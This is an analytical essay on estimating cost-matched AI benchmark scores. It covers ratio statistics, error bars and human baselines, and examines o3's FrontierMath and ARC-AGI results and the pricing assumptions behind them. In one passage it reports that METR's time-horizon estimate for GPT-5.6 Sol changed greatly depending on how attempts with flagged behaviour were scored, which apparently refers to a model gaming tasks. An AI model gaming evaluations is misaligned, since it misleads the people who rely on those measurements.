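Ratios are unreliable when the denominator might be zero. Franz (2007) points out in *Ratios* that if the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has neither a mean nor a variance. In the worst case, when the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one. An estimator who consults ten forecasters should therefore average the logarithms of their costs and compute one crossing point, instead of averaging ten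 crossing points.

The delta method, the usual textbook shortcut, treats the ratio as a straight-line function of its inputs, so it always gives a finite interval that is symmetrical around the estimate. If all four revised costs are independently uncertain by a factor of three, its 95% interval for the cost-matched score runs from 10% to 38%, and most of the upper half is above any score OpenAI announced. In *confidence interval or error of x intercept of a linear regression*, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2009) warned users of the statistical language R that this approach is very bad unless the denominator is well away from zero. He added that near zero "nothing really works".

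Fieller's method, from 1940, represents the uncertainty more accurately. It tests every candidate value of the ratio and keeps those that the data cannot reject. The kept values form a finite interval only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise, they may form two separate intervals that extend to infinity, or cover the whole number line, as *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes.

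With a factor-of-three error on each of the four guessed costs, D is 3.5 with a standard error of 2.2. Because D is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, Fieller's 95% set for o3 is unbounded and excludes only crossing points between about −11% and 13%. The cost-matched score can't exceed o3's full score of 25%, so a crossing above 25% means that the full score counts. In practice, the full score also counts when the crossing is far below zero, because this happens when the model is cheaper than people at both known scores and its cost advantage grows as the score rises. The set therefore allows cost-matched scores from about 13% to the full 25%.

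Even with real data, the estimate of where two fitted lines cross can be imprecise. *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (2015) compared six methods for locating that point, including Fieller's and the delta method. Its simulations needed more than 500 observations to produce usefully narrow intervals, whereas the organisers had only two points on each line.

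An estimator can avoid the ratio by asking only whether o3 cost less than people at 25%. The answer depends only on the difference ln a_H − ln h_H, which is stable even when the curves are parallel, so the 45% is more reliable than the 24%. Liu and Chen report a similar shift in health economics, where problems with ratios have turned attention to the *net benefit*, which is the money value of the health gained minus the extra cost.

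### Too few problems

Even with exact costs, the estimated score would still have some error from testing on a limited number of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For a score of 25% on about 290 problems, close to the number OpenAI commissioned, the interval is plus or minus 5 percentage points. If OpenAI used only the 180 problems of the early version, it is plus or minus 6.3 points.

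This error affects the cost-matched score unevenly, because the human cost of matching a score depends on the score. Suppose the $1,200 run would have scored 30% on an endless supply of similar problems. On the organisers' human curve, extended a little, people would need about $1,600 per problem to match that, so the cost-matched score is also 30%. If the run would have scored 20%, people could match it for about $620, and the cost-matched score is 18%. An interval of 20% to 30% for the headline score therefore becomes roughly 18% to 30% for the cost-matched score, even when every cost is known.

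However, the survey asked about the score on FrontierMath itself, so the choice of problems adds no error and only the randomness in the model's answers matters. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two-thirds of the variance comes from the answers and one-third from the choice of questions. Running the model several times on each question reduces only the variance from the answers. If OpenAI's light bar already combined many runs, a repeat would probably have given nearly the same score, and the margin of plus or minus 5 points applies mainly to claims about o3's general mathematical ability.

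The formula can also understate the error. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. FrontierMath's problems are separate pieces of work, so the correction there is probably small. The formula is also unreliable on very small benchmarks, and *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior assumption about the model's success rate and updates it with the results. With 290 problems and a score of 25%, the two methods give nearly the same result.

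Developers rarely publish any of this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that most of the evaluation literature treats scores as exact and gives no error bars.

### The wrong shape of curve

Even with exact figures for all four costs and thousands of problems, an estimator would still have to guess how the score rises between the two known points. The choice between a straight line and an S-curve matters more when the price is badly wrong, because the crossing point moves away from the known score at 25%. After a tenfold price rise, the straight line gives 13.0% and the S-curve 11.5%. In the simulation, the 5th percentile falls from 17.4% to 15.4%.

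More accurate prices can't remove this error, but another run at a budget near the crossing point can. The organisers would have learned more about the shape of the curve from a single o3 result at $500 per problem than from any refinement of the $7 figure.

### Doubts with a yes-or-no answer

If the light bar showed pass@k, the estimated score is 8%, whatever the costs were. Widening the interval around 24% to include 8% would misrepresent this doubt, because it would also add weight to 10%, 12% and 14%, which the doubt gives no reason to expect.

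The choice of scoring rule can change an estimate by more than its statistical error, as a recent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, published by eWeek, reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from five to 40 hours, when METR counted attempts with flagged behaviour as failures. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Both of these estimates are outside the 95% interval because it doesn't include uncertainty about which rule to use.

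The right method is a weighted mixture, which combines a separate distribution for each answer according to how likely that answer is. For o3, the mixture could give a 10% chance to the light bar being pass@k and divide the other 90% between the two readings of the tweet, with 72% for total costs and 18% for costs per problem. The factor-of-three errors from the simulation would still apply within each. These weights are illustrative, though they roughly follow the evidence that pass@k was unlikely and the organisers' change of mind.

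The simulation based on the revised costs alone gives a 78% chance that the score falls in Manifold's 20% to 30% range, a 22% chance for 10% to 20%, and almost no chance for 5% to 10%. The mixture gives those ranges 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that the full 25% counts drops from 45% to 34%. The mixture's mean is about 20%, but it averages three incompatible possibilities, none of which has 20% as its central estimate, so it is a poor guide for a trader placing a bet.

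New evidence can also change the probabilities in a mixture without changing any cost. If OpenAI had said how it selected the answers, that would have ruled out the 8% possibility or made it certain. The meaning of "the same task" is a similar doubt, since the estimate falls to about 11% if people may skip the problems they cannot solve. But only the organisers could settle that doubt, not OpenAI, because it concerns what the survey's rule means.

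## What later tests of o3 and of mathematicians showed about the estimate

Epoch AI could not check o3's score when OpenAI announced the model. According to The Decoder, Epoch's Elliot Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set of problems kept from the developer. Epoch ran its own tests after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It also held a competition in which people attempted FrontierMath problems, which gave the first measurements to compare with the organisers' guesses of $200 and $1,000 per problem.

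### The released o3

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its o3 results on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%. Gülen (2025) notes that this matched the lower of the two scores OpenAI had shown in December.

Epoch tested a different model, so its 10% does not refute the 25%. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and products and does not offer as much computation as the December version could use. Candid.Technology quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying the company had made the model more cost-efficient. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better scaffolding or more computation, and may have tested o3 on the early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

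The change in the problem set can explain only part of the gap. Between the two versions, research-level problems rose from 25% to 40% of the set, undergraduate-level ones fell from 25% to 20%, and graduate-level ones fell from 50% to 40%. The two easier tiers each shrank by a fifth, so if o3 solved no research-level problems and the problems within each tier stayed equally hard, its score would have dropped by a fifth, from 25% to 20%. If it did solve some, the drop would have been smaller.

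Epoch gave no dollar cost for the run, but its token limit caps the cost. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the standard budget at 100,000 tokens per problem, which would cost $10 even at $100 per million tokens, well above OpenAI's price for o3. A score of 10% for less than $10 is close to the organisers' lower point of 8% for $7, but that point was the input that mattered least to the estimate.

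A more useful figure comes from Epoch AI's later review of the survey, which put o3's highest score in Epoch's own tests at about 18.7%. On the organisers' line, that score would cost about $180 per problem. The actual cost was probably below $10 per problem, because even GPT-5, which Epoch tested later, used more than 100,000 tokens on only 3% of problems.

The December model may have needed more money than the released one to reach 18.7%. But by the organisers' figures, people would cost about $550 per problem at that score, so the December model could have cost 50 times as much as the released one and still met the cost condition. Both the first estimate of 16% and Neyman's 5–10% therefore look too low for what o3 could score without costing more than mathematicians.

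Epoch also collected evidence on how scores rise between two known points. It ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted the problems the model solved at least once. The share rose from 29% with one run to 39% with four, 43% with eight and 46% with all 32, so each doubling of the cost gained less than the one before. A straight line from the first figure to the last, which assumes equal gains per doubling, is three or four points too low in the middle. These are pass@k scores, which would not have counted in the survey, and a majority vote might behave differently. If o3's score flattened in the same way, the first estimate was a few points too low, but the revised one would hardly change.

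### Forty people and 23 problems

Epoch AI held its competition at MIT with around forty people. Some were undergraduates with very strong competition records, and others were subject experts who had a graduate degree or were working on a doctorate. Epoch divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. The teams could use the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

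Seven of the problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch chose to suit the experts taking part. (It dropped an eighth general problem because one of the participants had written it.)

The teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, averaging 19%. Together, they solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium effort, solved 22%, and every problem it solved was also solved by at least one team.

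Epoch considers 19% somewhat too low as a human baseline because no team had an expert in all four advanced fields. The pooled 35% is too generous because it gives people something like a pass@8, while the model had one attempt. As a compromise, Epoch settled on 20–30% for these 23 problems.

The competition was also harder than the benchmark, because 70% of its problems were research-level, compared with 40% of the benchmark's. Epoch therefore reweighted the results by tier, which raised the average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. Its baseline of roughly 30–50% for FrontierMath as a whole comes from these two figures.

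Epoch was not sure whether the adjustment was sound. The same weights give o4-mini about 37%, but it scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easy even for their tiers. The competition also had few of these problems. Only three were graduate-level, and they had to represent 40% of the benchmark, so each one accounts for about 13 points of the adjusted score.

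The time limit is another weakness. Participants who answered a follow-up survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, whereas the organisers imagined a graduate student working for three days. Epoch thinks people might do substantially better with more time.

### What people cost per problem

A team of five working for 4.5 hours put in 22.5 person-hours, or just under one hour per problem. At the organisers' rate of $50 an hour, a team cost $49 per problem and scored 19%. Eight teams cost $391 per problem and scored 35% between them. A log-linear fit through these two points, extended below 19%, gives a human cost of $12 per problem at 8% and $107 at 25%. Adjusting the scores for difficulty lowers these costs to $6 and $31.

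Epoch actually paid less than $50 an hour. It offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to each of the other participants. If each prize was for a whole team, the total was about $6,000, or $33 an hour, though people don't enter mathematics competitions for the wage.

The organisers' $200 and $1,000 are 9 to 33 times the competition figures. Much of the difference arises because the teams could skip problems that looked hopeless. With skipping allowed, the organisers' curve gives $11 and $96, close to the competition's unadjusted $12 and $107.

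The organisers' guesses about working time also look reasonable. A team spent about five hours of work, or $260, per problem solved, close to the organisers' guess of four hours for a fairly easy one. If people had to spend $260 on every problem, a score of 19% would cost a little under half what the organisers' line implies. Halving the organisers' human costs lowers the estimate from 24% to about 21%.

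The organisers have since decided how to treat skipping, at least for their 2026 survey. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* sets out the method:

1. Rank the problems by what people would need to spend to solve them.
2. If the AI solves N% of the problems, add up the human costs of the cheapest N%.
3. For each problem the AI fails, add the highest cost from that group.

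People therefore get almost no credit for skipping. The method gives $195 per problem at 8% and $846 at 25% when applied to the organisers' human curve for the 2025 question. The estimate for o3 is 23.4%.

The competition figures still matter if you think people should be free to skip problems. The table below shows their effect on the estimate, first with the organisers' lower point for o3 (8% for $7) and then with Epoch's best result (18.7%, priced at $10). The upper point is 25% for $1,200 in both cases.

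| Source of human costs | Human cost at 8% | Human cost at 25% | Estimate with organisers' lower point | Estimate with Epoch's o3 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' guesses | $200 | $1,000 | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| Competition, $50 an hour | $12 | $107 | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| Competition, $150 an hour | $35 | $320 | 17.3% | 22.9% |
| Adjusted for difficulty, $50 an hour | $6 | $31 | even 8% costs too much | 19.5% |
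| Adjusted for difficulty, $150 an hour | $18 | $92 | 12.6% | 21.1% |

The estimate depends heavily on what people cost if it uses the organisers' lower point, but stays between 19% and 25% if it uses Epoch's result. This assumes that the released o3 is a fair substitute for the December model at low spending, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm. However, the pooled score overstates how well people did, so their real cost at 25% was probably higher than the competition rows suggest, which would raise those estimates.

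### How the 24% lost its asterisk

Binksmith and colleagues marked o3's 24% with an asterisk to show it was unconfirmed, but later on the same page they wrote "o3 scored 24%!" without one. Epoch AI's table of the survey results also omits the asterisk, giving "24% after o3".

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her predictions in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A note to her table says that OpenAI claimed o3 got 24%. OpenAI had in fact announced 25.2%, according to The Decoder, and had made no claim about what o3 would score on a human budget.

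The slip changes the score by only about one point because the organisers' estimate happened to be close to the headline score. If they had stayed with 16%, the same slip would have understated OpenAI's claim by nine points. Even the one-point slip makes readers think that 24% is a test result.

The choice of source also affects comparisons over time. The survey's starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's run and the organisers' cost estimates, while its final figure of 40.7% came from Epoch's tests. The gain between those two figures is about 17 points. Using Epoch's own results for both, the gain is 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%.

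### The dispute over o3-mini's 32%

OpenAI used its own tools to get a score of 32% for o3-mini, and one version of Manifold's FrontierMath question resolved to "above 30%" because of that score. In the comments on the replacement market, a trader called bens asked why it had. He thought internal results were unreliable because companies had too much incentive to inflate them, and that a benchmark score meant nothing unless every model was tested under the same conditions. He compared OpenAI's figure to an SAT score from someone who had unlimited time and internet access and threw out the worst nine of ten attempts.

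Another trader, Bayesian, agreed that discarding bad runs would be malpractice but saw no sign that OpenAI had done so. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was genuine, and thought that the survey was about AI systems, including their scaffolding, and that Epoch's standard set-up measured a weaker system.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Bens wanted a fair comparison between models, for which identical conditions matter a lot. The survey was about the best eligible performance by any system, so Bayesian's reading fits its rules better, but those rules still required a cost check. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* could resolve to yes after o3-mini's 32% without a cost check, because its rules required only a credible report of a score from a fully automated method.

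Bayesian suggested that a company might run 10,000 copies of a model on each problem. Extending the organisers' human curve to 32% gives a human cost of about $1,900 per problem, so 10,000 attempts would meet the cost condition only if each cost less than 19 cents. The single attempt with a Python tool that OpenAI described would almost certainly have met the condition. A token count from OpenAI would have settled this part of the dispute.

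The decision was up to Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* confirms. By the end of the year, the decision no longer affected the survey's answer, because newer models had scored well above 32% in Epoch's own tests.

### The 40.7% resolution and the scores since

The survey's FrontierMath question resolved at 40.7%, 0.7 percentage points above the median forecast of 40%. OpenAI had reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). On 290 problems, 40.3% and 40.7% differ by one problem.

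The cost condition, which took so much guesswork for o3, made no difference to the final resolution. Epoch AI's account does not mention a cost check, but the score would have passed one easily. In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit to one million tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out of tokens. At $100 per million tokens, a model that used the whole allowance would cost $100 per problem. At a score of 40.7%, people would cost about $4,400 per problem on the organisers' curve and about $135 on the cheapest competition curve.

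Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. At the benchmark's launch, it had estimated that only 7% were faulty. Some errors had lowered models' scores. After finding a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems, Epoch credited several models, including GPT-5.2, with a correct answer. OpenAI's 25% for o3 came from an early version of the uncorrected set, so that score may somewhat understate the model's ability.

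Scores on the corrected version are far above those of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set and 88% of Tier 4, a group of exceptionally difficult problems that Epoch added in 2025. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 100% as the best Tier 4 score by late November, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2. Epoch's token limit still caps the cost of its own runs, but it does not show what each model's run actually cost.

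Epoch's newer benchmark sets the budget in dollars. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each AI $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. They fixed the budget partly because companies often announce mathematical results without disclosing the number of attempts or the computation used. The most that GPT-6 Astra could have spent on these problems is therefore known, but there is no measured human cost to compare it with, because no person had solved them.

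## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI: tokens known, price unknown

The $2,000 and $350,000 that the survey's organisers used in their FrontierMath estimate were also estimates. Both were based on a test that ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, ran on a preview version of o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize knew how many tokens the model had used but not the price per token, and it has since tried three different prices.

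### Three prices for the same tokens

The test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two levels of effort. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% and used 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample. Ord (2025) calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle in the 1,024-sample run, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains.

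ARC Prize originally estimated that the lighter run cost about $20 per puzzle. It also gave a cost of $6,677 for a similar run on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million tokens.

In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and its estimate for the lighter run rose to about $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table below shows the recalculated costs for the semi-private puzzles.

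| Price per million tokens | Lighter run, total | Lighter run, per puzzle | Heavier run, total | Heavier run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro, March 2025) | $20,100 | $201 | $3,420,000 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro, December 2025) | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

The last row matches ARC Prize's current totals, although ARC Prize's table drops the 80 cents and gives $26 per puzzle for the lighter run. The middle row is slightly higher than the $30,000 per puzzle that circulated in spring 2025, which is ten times a rounded $3,000. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gave that figure, as did Ord. OpenAI did not respond to Sherwood News' request for comment.

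Compared with the costs behind the FrontierMath estimate, the second price is ten times higher and the third about a third higher.

### A row that kept the old price

One o3 cost in ARC Prize's current table is inconsistent with the other three. The table lists $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, for the lighter run on the 400 public puzzles. That is ten times the original $6,677 and implies a price of about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle. ARC Prize apparently updated the other three rows in December 2025 but left this one at o1-pro's price.

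OpenAI's o3 used fewer tokens on each public puzzle than on each semi-private one, about 278,000 compared with 335,000, although the table appears to show that the public puzzles cost six times as much.

The public runs also show why a token count is better than a ratio for estimating cost. The programmer Simon Willison had only the 172-fold ratio, so he multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the heavier run on the public puzzles. But ARC Prize's table lists 9.5 billion tokens for that run, only 86 times as many as the lighter one used. At the same $60 per million tokens, that comes to $570,000, about half of Willison's figure. On the semi-private puzzles, the heavier run used 170 times as many tokens as the lighter one, so multiplying by 172 gives nearly the right cost.

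### Was o1-pro a good substitute?

ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop defended the switch to o1-pro's price by pointing to how much computation o3 had used at test time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quotes him as calling o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost". According to Ord, ARC Prize also switched because it had noticed that its estimate for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model.

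Neither reason is very strong. The token count already includes all 1,024 samples. A higher price per token is appropriate only if each of o3's tokens also took more computation to produce, and a large number of samples is no evidence of that. If o1-pro's price was high because the model did a lot of extra computation for each billed token, applying that price to all of o3's samples might count the extra computation twice.

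The second reason assumes that a better model costs more, but OpenAI's models soon provided a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, o4-mini scored 21% on these puzzles for about five cents each, while o1-pro cost roughly $11 per puzzle, about 220 times as much, for a comparable score.

The choice of price also affected what people concluded about o3. At the original price, Ord thought o3 broke the trend of the o1 models by scoring better for the money at every level of spending. At o1-pro's price, o3 was barely above that trend, and he thought the remaining gap could come from OpenAI having trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so he was less impressed by the step from o1 to o3. The latest price puts o3 back near its original position on the cost axis, which makes his argument from price much weaker but doesn't affect his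 point about training data.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI told ARC Prize the released o3 was a smaller model than the preview, so the released model's price could be much too low for the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model's scores on the semi-private puzzles as 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 75.7%. The difference in size may be why ARC Prize used o3-pro's price instead, though its note gives no reason.

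### People at $5 per puzzle

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Ord says his ten-year-old child can solve one in about four minutes. At that pace, $5 per puzzle works out to a generous $75 an hour.

At the three prices, o3's lighter run cost 4, 40 or 5 times as much as people, and the heavier run about 700, 7,000 or 900 times as much. The 75.7% score would meet a cost condition like the survey's only if the price were below $15 per million tokens, and the 87.5% score only if it were below nine cents. So even without knowing the true price, an outsider could be confident that neither score met the condition.

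The cost-matched score depends on which price is used. A single sample of 56,000 tokens costs $3.35 at the first price, $33.50 at o1-pro's and $4.47 at o3-pro's. At the first price or o3-pro's, o3 could have attempted every puzzle once for less than people would cost, and its cost-matched score would be its single-attempt score. At o1-pro's price, one typical attempt would have exceeded the budget. The two published scores do not show how well o3 did with a single sample, and the formula for the crossing point cannot be used to estimate this, because o3 already cost more than people at the lower score.

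The heavier run solved about 12 more puzzles per hundred, and at the latest price, each additional puzzle solved cost more than $38,000.

### How a $10,000 limit removed the record score

When ARC Prize revised its prices in March 2025, o3's 87.5% score at high compute disappeared from the public leaderboard's chart. According to a note quoted by Sherwood News, the chart showed only systems "which required less than $10,000 to run".

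Ord took the limit to be $10,000 per puzzle. This fits the timing, because the price of the heavier run rose from $3,420 to $34,200 per puzzle in March, which put it over the limit. If Ord is right, the latest price of $4,560 would bring the record score back under the limit.

But ARC Prize's wording suggests that the limit applies to the whole run. In December 2024 it said that the 75.7% score qualified for first place because the costs were below $10,000, and it put the total cost at about $2,000. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 ARC Prize post, also compares a $10,000 testing limit with the total cost of a model's run. If the limit covers the whole run, the run that scored 87.5% was far over it at all three prices and never qualified.

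The 75.7% result is therefore the doubtful one. The run that produced it stays within the limit only if tokens cost less than about $299 per million. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost $20,100, twice the limit, yet Ord describes the revised chart as still showing it at $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize either applied the limit per puzzle, as Ord thought, or made an exception for a score it had already accepted.

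### What a list price includes

All three proxies are list prices, meaning what OpenAI charged its customers. A list price reflects the cost of hardware and electricity, but also the company's profit margin, or its loss if it sells below cost. Outsiders can't easily separate the cost from the profit or loss.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Prices fell slightly faster when the analysis included closed models. For models with middling scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the overall price dropped suddenly with no matching drop among open models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused this. A company can therefore cut its list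 price without making the model cheaper to run.

The right figure to use depends on the question. The survey's rule was about how much computation a person's wages could buy, so applying it requires the list price. Working out what OpenAI gave up to get 87.5% requires the company's own cost, which none of the three proxies provides.

The same distinction applies to people. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize calculates that a human brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute test session, assuming 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It calls this a closer proxy for comparing people with AI than the fee it paid participants. The electricity figure would be a reasonable comparison for a model's electricity cost, but ARC Prize reports what a customer pays to use a model, so wages are the better match.

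### Prices that fall every year

The date of a price matters too. Gundlach and colleagues combined token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to October 2025. For each benchmark they fitted a regression of the form

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b₂ × time

where p is the model's score. The coefficient b₂ shows how quickly the cost falls for a given score. In their main analysis, they left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. After they restricted the data to open models and removed the decline in hardware prices, a factor of about 3 per year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

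The rate of decline varied a lot with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified used just 21 data points, too few to show that the cost had fallen at all.

Using these rates to adjust o3-pro's price for the year between o3's test and ARC Prize's second revision gives only weak support for o1-pro's price. At 5 to 10 times per year, $80 in December 2025 becomes $400 to $800 in December 2024, a range that includes o1-pro's $600. But the rates for the lowest and highest groups would give anything from $136 to about $2,500. The rates also measure the cost of reaching a score, which falls both when tokens get cheaper and when a new model needs fewer of them. The number of tokens in o3's run is fixed, so only the fall in token prices applies.

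Gundlach and colleagues found that although the price of a given level of performance had fallen, the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, because developers kept moving to larger models that reason for longer.

### Should a result keep the price of its own day?

For a question like the survey's, the estimate should use prices from the time of the run, because nobody could pay for a run in December 2024 at December 2025 prices. Ord similarly warns that the costs of the released o3, four months after the preview, may be a poor guide to what the preview cost.

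The o3 preview had no price when it was tested. The closest prices in time are the $60 that ARC Prize used in the month of the test and the $600 it adopted three months later, which differ tenfold. The $80 price is further away in time but belongs to a model from the o3 family. The best estimate for December 2024 is probably a range that includes all three prices.

Someone who wants the same performance today would use a newer model, so the cost of the 2024 run, at old or new prices, doesn't show what that performance costs now. ARC Prize's *Results* lists dozens of models from 2026 that score above 87.5% on the original puzzles, and their costs are the relevant figures. Repricing the 2024 run is useful mainly for putting many models on one chart, where applying the same rule to every model matters more than choosing the right date.

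### Scores that ARC Prize estimated

ARC Prize had to estimate o3's score as well as its cost on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that it launched in March 2025. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports launch estimates of 4% for the low-compute preview of o3 and 1% for o1-pro. According to a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard, such estimates are based on partial testing and o1-pro's price.

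The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles, so a score of 4% means solving about five. If ARC Prize tested only a quarter of the set, the estimate could be based on one solved puzzle, and solving one more or one fewer would change the score to about 7% or zero.

Partial results can also be biased. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 original puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also did poorly on at lower effort, so 82% was too high an estimate for the full set. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives 30%, which is presumably too low, since o3 scored 53% at medium effort. With no assumption about the missing answers, the score could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off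 the leaderboard.

At medium effort, only seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. The score would have been 57% if ARC Prize had excluded those puzzles, so the choice mattered much less.

Later tests could not confirm the 4%. The released o3 scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 2.9% at medium, but it was a different model from the preview. The two differed more in cost than in score. ARC Prize measured $1.22 and $2.52 per puzzle for the released model, while the estimate for the preview, based on o1-pro's price, was about $200 per puzzle on the easier, original set.

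ARC Prize still uses proxy prices when it tests a model before release. Another leaderboard note describes provisional costs for an unreleased model, based on the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize promises to retest the model once it is on sale. It also marks some results as "preview", which means they are unofficial and may come from incomplete tests. This is good practice because readers can see which numbers are likely to change and why.

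### Costs on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. It did not need a proxy price for the model, whose list price Willison gives as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Separate prices matter for an agent that rereads a long history before each move, because pricing all its tokens at the output rate could overstate the bill as much as fivefold. A single price was probably good enough for o3's puzzles, since a short puzzle led to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

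The semi-private set has 55 games, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run, which cost $18,817, came to $342 per game. Its best run with the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, or $475 per game. ARC Prize found that when GPT-6 Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the one that let it keep its reasoning.

ARC Prize paid human participants $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so an attempt cost $12.78, or $17.78 if it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost 19 times as much as a successful human attempt. If people finished only half the games they tried, each finished game would cost about $31, and the model would still be 11 times as expensive. The costs would be equal only if people failed about 25 times for every success.

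If the cost of this performance falls as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found on other benchmarks, the 19-fold gap will close in roughly 15 to 22 months. But their data covered question sets and coding tasks, not games with long histories.

A model can cost a lot to run and still score low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to run on the same 55 games and scored 1.5%. In response, ARC Prize planned a hard spending limit for each game.

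OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness underrated its models. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are those of the adapted harness, which preserves reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test because the standard harness discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize defended the standard harness as the fairer way to compare providers, but since September it has reported results for both harnesses.

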